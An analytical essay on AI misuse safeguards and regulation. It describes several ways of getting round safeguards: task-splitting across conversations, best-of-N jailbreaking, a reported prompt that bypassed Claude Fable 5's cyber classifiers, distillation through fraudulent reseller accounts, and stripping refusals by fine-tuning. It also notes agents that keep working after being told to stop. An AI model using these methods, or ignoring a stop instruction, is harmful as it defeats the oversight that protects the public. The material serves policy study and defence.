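An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI policy lead gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question has many innocent explanations, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

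Suppose one customer in 100,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are ten times as likely as other customers to ask each of four questions. After one question, the chance that the customer is an attacker is about 0.01%, well below the 0.1% threshold for blocking. After all four, it is about 9%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates how well the method works because it treats the questions as independent. A professional tester who asks one of them is likely to ask the others, which is another reason to combine monitoring with vetting.

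Monitoring can also catch persistence. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting a request with small changes, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

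When one customer sends 300 near-copies of a request, a filter that checks each one individually has 300 chances to fail. Comparing the requests makes the repetition easy to spot, and such repetition rarely has an innocent explanation.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the problems of attackers who coordinate across accounts and agents that keep working after someone has told them to stop. The second problem can arise without a malicious customer.

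### What the monitoring costs in privacy

A company can compare conversations only if someone has stored them. Before June 2026, many of Anthropic's business customers had zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic discarded their prompts and answers after processing. Anthropic ended this for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, and now keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

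By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored business traffic. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Under rules it published in November 2025, Anthropic could keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

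These controls are fairly strict, but a bank or a law firm may be unable to let another company store its clients' secrets, even under close guard. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August 2026 it announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns in customers' conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem without seeing the text, and can use that to decide whether to act against the account.

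Anthropic soon announced something similar, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after consulting more than 100 customers. Companies can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and any flags go to their own staff. Eligible customers could have zero retention on the Fable models until the new system was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstated the change, since 30-day retention was still the default in November.

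Anthropic's version should work well against someone who steals an employee's login, because the employer wants to catch the thief. It is weaker if the employer misuses the model, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply during the transition. An attack that uses stolen logins from five employers could also go unnoticed, because each separate store would hold only part of the evidence. Neither company explained in its announcement whether its system can connect the parts.

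The ordinary rules for OpenAI's API contain a similar compromise. OpenAI stores monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content from them. It can withdraw that exclusion from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but it promises advance written notice, which would also warn a customer who was planning misuse.

### Customers who come back after a ban

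A person whose account is banned can open another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may have looked normal individually.

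Anthropic said the companies reached Claude through services that resell access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. It could replace any account that Anthropic banned. Checking the reseller's identity would reveal little about its customers, and banning all its accounts would also cut off any ordinary customers who were using it to get around a location block.

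These were organised operations with money behind them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, one teenager got round a ban by opening a second account.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, a teacher and five pupils. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

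OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

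OpenAI and the victims disagree about what happened during the review. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covered lawsuits by people who were at the school. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police, but that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quotes doesn't directly address whether the investigators recommended calling the police. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

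OpenAI has since conceded that its threshold was too high. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now report the same account. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Michigan Public (2026). One family's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to accept and elaborate on users' violent thoughts. That would be a failure in the model's weights, separate from the decision not to call the police.

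A lower threshold also produces more false reports. Suppose a company's systems flag 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, 20 of those users are planning an attack, and reviewers report 90% of the 20 and wrongly report 1% of the rest. The police would hear about 18 real plans and about 1,000 people who weren't planning anything. OpenAI has said it avoids over-reporting partly because an unexpected police visit can be distressing. Still, stopping even a few attacks like this one may well justify 1,000 visits. The old criteria seem hard to defend in any case, since few people would type out a target, a weapon and a date.

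### What Canadian legislators asked for

Federal ministers met OpenAI within two weeks of the shooting and asked it for a direct point of contact with Canadian police, which it agreed to set up. The government also asked its expert panel whether chatbot companies should have a legal duty to report imminent threats of violence, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) objected to using online-harms law for this purpose. He was responding to reports that the AI minister might press companies to report more of what they find in private chats.

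Bill C-34, which followed in June 2026, does not impose a general duty to report. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, and direct the user to a service where a person is immediately available. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police, the RCMP. Chatbot services would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

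The duty to interrupt applies to the conversation, so a company would probably meet it with a classifier or by training the model. Interrupting her might have helped if Van Rootselaar had been willing to talk to someone. But the failures that OpenAI has admitted were in its account controls. It didn't call the police, and it didn't notice when she came back. The bill would leave the decision to call the police to guidelines, and the government's summary doesn't mention banned users who return.

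The bill excludes private messages between people to protect their privacy, yet it covers conversations with chatbots, which can be at least as intimate. A reporting rule also works only where the company can read what its systems flag. OpenAI can do this for consumer ChatGPT, which zero retention doesn't cover, but may not be able to for a chatbot that another business builds on its API.

British Columbia has pressed for more. It sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Days later, its attorney general said she had asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). In early December, C-34 was still in committee,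 with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year.

### Grok's image editing and the Online Safety Act

In January 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* puts the total at millions of non-consensual sexualised images of women and children.

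xAI first responded with an account control. On 9 January, Grok began telling people who asked for images in public replies on X that only paying subscribers could have them. Free users could still edit pictures with a button elsewhere on X, in the separate Grok app and on Grok's website. A payment record makes a customer easier to trace, which may deter some people, but subscribers could still make the same images. The British prime minister's office complained that the change had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

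About five days later, X said it had blocked Grok's account on the network from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. This addressed the problem much more directly because it restricted what the system would produce for anyone, but it covered only one way of reaching Grok. Reporters soon found that the standalone version would remove clothing from photographs of women.

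Britain's Online Safety Act had a similar gap. The Act covers services where users share content with one another, so the regulator, Ofcom, was able to open an investigation into X on 12 January. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. The Act did not cover a chatbot at all if it only let people interact with the chatbot itself, didn't search several websites or databases, and couldn't generate pornography. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule requiring age checks on services that publish pornography.

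The Act could therefore apply to the standalone chatbot because of its users' ages, but not because of the illegal images it made for adults. X became responsible under the Act for an image once somebody posted it on X, but not if somebody made the same image in the Grok app and emailed it to the victim's employer. Later in February, the British government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

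## Export controls and the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. This was a very broad reading of the department's powers over chatbots, whereas Ofcom had read its powers over the standalone Grok service narrowly. Anthropic shut both products down worldwide on the evening of the order. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and the main product change Anthropic made in that time was a new classifier.

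Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They work best for things that someone can carry or copy, such as chips or model weights. In this case the weights stayed on the servers, and the dispute was about who could query the model.

### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, went on sale on 9 June at the same price. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers passed risky requests to an older model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with suspected distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to vetted defenders.

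The classifiers therefore accounted for most of the difference between the two. When Anthropic set them to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to get past the safeguards. In a separate bounty programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic wrote at launch that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, but it hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it would notice attackers before they did much harm.

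Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have had something close to Mythos 5 without being vetted. That possibility explains much of the alarm in Washington, regardless of how much this particular bypass achieved.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

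Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, according to Fortune (2026). They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' leading models. The Decoder reported that at least five more companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

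Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a company source who described a 1 p.m. Eastern call giving Anthropic 90 minutes to take both products down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

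The government did not publish the letter, and for the first few days the public knew its terms mainly from Anthropic's description. Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the central requirement that Anthropic obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

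### How the two products came back

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

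Mythos 5 came back first, though it had fewer safeguards. It depended on account controls, and the government could go through a list of users and approve them. Fable 5 was for the general public and depended on classifiers, which Anthropic was still changing. Read literally, the letter let a foreign engineer at Anthropic use the model with the cyber classifiers off, but not the same model with them on.

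The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained its new classifier against Amazon's technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export law, diversion means a controlled item reaching someone who shouldn't have it.

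Another developer would learn little from this about how good a repair has to be. Four members of the House of Representatives had asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria would lead him to lift the requirement. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

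One customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. The company argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its legal powers. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that the company dropped the case after access returned, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

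### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it notify a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will use the item.

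Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters usually concern specific buyers. In this one, the department invoked a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries and applied it to every foreigner.

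The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, had instead put model weights on the list of controlled technologies and capped chip exports to particular countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

The Diffusion Rule treated the weights as the thing to protect. This was sensible for its purpose, because the developer's other safeguards don't come with a copy of the weights. But the rule would have done nothing about Amazon's bypass, since a customer who gets a forbidden answer from a hosted model never receives the weights.

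*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what else an export control could cover. A control on the weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to fix the fault. A control on dangerous answers is more promising, because the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter restricted the models themselves and didn't say which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

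The remaining issue is whether giving someone access to the model is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The government's case depends on whether answering a foreigner's question "releases" the model.

Past practice suggests that using Fable 5 remotely doesn't count as an export, since users see only the model's answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau said potential access to a technology wasn't a release either.

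The government's best reply is probably that if a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers (distillation), then each answer gives away a little of the model. This has some force, since Anthropic itself had complained of distillation on a huge scale. But the essay points to a close parallel in ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly work backwards from object code to something like the source. It is hard to see why distillation should lead to a different result. The distillation argument also has little to do with Amazon's finding, which concerned hacking.

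In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer power to regulate remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that the department did not already have this power. The bill is decent but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubtful point. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he was much less sure that it covered remote access.

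### What a nationality check would have achieved

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but Anthropic says it cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

Anthropic could not have screened users by passport alone. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under the regulations, so a French passport doesn't settle whether its holder may use the model. Foreign persons also include companies incorporated abroad. Business customers are harder to screen because the account holder is often not the person using the model. For example, an American bank might hold the account while a contractor in Toronto types the prompts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a customer's internal tools and automated agents may also call a restricted model on behalf of foreign staff.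 Anthropic would have had to rely on each customer to check its own people.

If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners before June, it could have complied fully with the order. The bypass would still have worked for every American, including criminals, and for anyone using a stolen American login, because the classifier would have been no stronger. The order contained the reported risk only because Anthropic couldn't limit the block to foreigners.

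Officials may well have expected a complete shutdown, since they had spent the day asking for one. If so, they used export law as an indirect way to order a recall. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued for a transparent and fair statutory process.

The order also cut off defenders who were meant to have Mythos 5's hacking abilities. A way around Fable 5's classifiers was a weak reason to do that, but there may have been another. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If that happened, the account controls had failed, and restricting who could use the model makes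 more sense as a response to that than to a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

Later that month the government took a different approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. The arrangement restricted accounts directly, so nobody had to check users' nationality or argue about the meaning of "export". But it depended on OpenAI's consent, and the company said such reviews were not sustainable.

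### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. On this account, the bypass only allowed requests that were probably harmless and that the classifiers blocked as a safety margin. The order would then have removed one source of this help and left the others, including Kimi K2.7, which no US licence requirement on Anthropic could affect.

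Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She said that defenders use the technique, and she did not consider it a jailbreak.

Officials described the jailbreak as much more serious. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, wrote that it got through the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In a Politico passage quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official said the government had turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Another complained of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's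 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

These accounts could differ so much partly because a demonstration shows only the minimum a bypass can do. Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers in Amazon's report with what other models could produce. This is good evidence that those answers weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence about what the same prompts would have drawn out of Fable 5 on a harder target, where the model is far better than Haiku. To settle that, testers would have to try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can complete. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but most of the public technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in resuming sales.

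Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, the order looks harder to justify, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. On the published evidence, Anthropic's description of this bypass is more convincing than Sacks's, mainly because Anthropic named specific models and tasks in its comparison and Sacks offered nothing similar.

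It doesn't follow that halting access was unreasonable on the day. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary, makes the case for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Let p be the chance that a bypass opens up the model's full hacking ability, H the expected harm from each day of exposure if it does, and B the benefit that users lose on each day without the model. A halt is worthwhile while

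pH > B.

If H were 200 times B (an invented figure), a halt would make sense whenever p was above 0.5%. Officials who had just heard from Amazon and several other companies could reasonably have put p higher than that. They knew that classifiers kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities, and they had little time to check.

The same reasoning makes a long halt harder to defend, because testing should quickly raise or lower p, and B includes the work of defenders who would otherwise be finding and fixing flaws. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The argument for stopping first depends on the quality of the review that follows, and the letter stated no reasons, so Anthropic had little idea of what it had to disprove.

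A narrower halt might also have worked. Anthropic could have sent every request to inspect code for flaws to a weaker model until the new classifier was ready, as it already did with most biology requests. Programmers would have lost one of the model's best uses, but people using it to read contracts would have noticed no change.

Anthropic's broader complaint was that a narrow jailbreak isn't enough to justify a recall, because every company's safeguards are vulnerable to them. Anthropic was right that the weakness is common. AISI had found a way past every system it tested in 2025, and Jassy's own warning covered the whole industry. Yet Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied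 this. A consistent rule would need some measure of how severe a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since begun drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a general control with technical thresholds, so that developers know in advance which models concern the department. A threshold based on a model's ability without safeguards would put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same category, because they have the same weights. To treat them differently, the department would have to test each product with its safeguards on, and test Fable 5 again whenever Anthropic changed the classifiers.

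## The EU AI Act's line between model and system

Under the EU's AI Act, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably count as one AI model and two AI systems. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) has duties that depend mainly on how capable the model is, while the duties for an AI system depend mostly on what people use it for.

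Under the Act, the provider of a model or system is the company that puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on Fable 5 and sells it to a hospital, Anthropic is the provider of the model, the firm is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer.

### Who owes what, and from when

In this example, Anthropic has at least the duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires these providers to document the model's training and testing, explain its abilities and limitations to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose "systemic risk",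 the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

For systems, the Act bans a few practices and requires disclosure of some AI-generated content. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates below follow the regulation that postponed them, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

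| Rules | Who must follow them | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Model providers | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as marking AI-generated content | Providers and deployers of certain systems | 2 August 2026; for marking, 2 December 2026 if the system was already on sale |
| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | System providers, and deployers who use a system for that purpose | 2 December 2026 |
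| High-risk uses such as hiring | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can now enforce the model rules. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic is therefore already subject to enforcement, while the software firm and the hospital have another year before the high-risk rules apply to them.

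They may have longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If Anthropic retrains a classifier or replaces the model underneath the hiring tool, it is unclear whether that changes the tool's design, and the software firm might not know about the update.

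The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sole charge of most systems whose provider also made the model. The Office would supervise Anthropic's own Claude app, but a national authority would supervise the hiring tool because a different company built it. If a fault in Anthropic's classifier caused the tool to fail, the national authority's powers would mainly cover the two organisations that couldn't fix the classifier.

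A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's control can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. A safeguard could change several times before the office replies. Anthropic, for example, trained a new cyber classifier for Fable 5 in about two weeks.

### Reducing risk beyond the weights

The Act's rules for models extend beyond the weights. *Article 55*, the provision on systemic risk reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers risks from the development, sale or use of a model. A provider can hardly reduce the risks of a model's use without considering who uses it and what screens their requests.

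Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Providers that haven't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Measure 5.1 of the Code, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), commits signatories to safety measures that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle". Its examples include filtering, staged access and tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk. Filtering can mean cleaning the training data, which affects the weights, or using a classifier to screen requests and answers. Staged access is an account control. Tools for other companies can help with safeguards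 the developer doesn't control, such as most tool permissions.

The Code's safety chapter (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) says that it applies to models, not AI systems. But the same paragraph says that providers should consider the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. This is sensible in a rule for models, because the same weights can be much more dangerous with different software around them.

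The Code also partly covers safeguards that change after release. Signatories must monitor their models on the market and run lighter evaluations at points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute, who has access or what the model can reach. For example, if Anthropic gave many more customers access to Mythos 5, that could prompt a new evaluation even though the weights were the same. The main weakness is that each company chooses its own points, although it must justify them to the AI Office.

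To judge whether Anthropic had reduced the risk enough, the AI Office would have to test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with their own safeguards on, as well as the bare model.

A duty that covers both the model and the system is also harder to evade. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a US company whose facial recognition system was trained on up to three billion images, told privacy regulators that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of face data. Clearview kept operating in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. These outcomes depended mainly on differences in privacy law, but the case shows what a company can gain by separating its model from the rest of the system. A provider with duties under Article 55 would struggle to make Clearview's argument because it must also address risks from the model's use.

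### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The ban that took effect on 2 December is the Act's clearest example of a rule that doesn't depend on one layer. It covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it intends the system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

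The regulation's introductory text lists safeguards that could count, including data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, content filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse. These cover the weights, the system prompt, classifiers and account controls. Providers can choose the combination, but it must demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around it.

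If the EU ban had applied to Grok's image editing in January 2026, neither the paywall nor the later block on X would probably have been enough, because people could still make the images with the standalone version. The ban covers that version, which Ofcom couldn't investigate for illegal images. The AI Office would be responsible for both versions, because xAI made the model and X is one of the very large platforms whose built-in AI systems the office supervises.

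The ban will be harder to apply to open-weight image models. The Act normally exempts free and open-source systems, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption doesn't extend to prohibited practices. However, the ban covers only images that people can make "without requiring significant technical modification". If refusals in image models are as easy to train away as those in language models, removing them takes little computing power but changes the weights, so it is unclear whether this counts as a significant modification.

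If courts treat that as a significant modification, the provider is responsible only for the version it released. If they don't, refusal training alone will rarely be enough for an open-weight image model, and the provider will have to keep the ability out of the weights. The introductory text says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and it mentions open-source releases. This suggests some leniency about fixing copies the provider no longer controls, but it doesn't settle what the provider must do before release.

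### Training compute as a trigger

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) has the capabilities that trigger the systemic-risk duties. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, and using it doesn't require agreement on a test of dangerous abilities.

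The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. It requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the threshold is under review.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter think the threshold will soon cover too many models. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about five to 15 providers. In a statement published with it, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They asked for a higher threshold or one that also depends on capabilities, and for a quick way to challenge the presumption.

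Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would fall on the same side of any compute threshold. This matters much less under the AI Act than it would for export controls, because the Act's threshold only determines whether Anthropic has to assess and reduce the risks. Anthropic can then use classifiers for one product and vetted access for the other.

### The one-third guideline

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens under the Commission's guidelines if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model, or a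 third of 10²³ for another general-purpose model.

These amounts are vastly larger than what it takes to remove a model's refusals. A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Hossain and colleagues stripped the refusals from Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples. Suppose each example was 500 tokens long and the model went through the set ten times. Then D is 320,000, and the attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.3 × 10²⁴.

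| Amount of training | Operations |
|---|---|
| A third of 10²⁵ (fallback for systemic-risk models) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A third of Llama-3-70B's original training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| A third of 10²³ (fallback for other models) | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The 300-million-token attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Removing Llama-3-70B's refusals with 64 examples | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

On these assumptions, someone could repeat the attack on Llama about 16 million times before reaching a third of the original compute. Longer examples or more passes would change the figure, but not enough to matter. Even when O'Brien and colleagues tried to train biology knowledge back into their filtered models, they used less than a two-thousandth of the lower fallback amount. Changing the system prompt uses no training compute, but it can make a model more willing to help with misuse, as it did with Grok 4.20.

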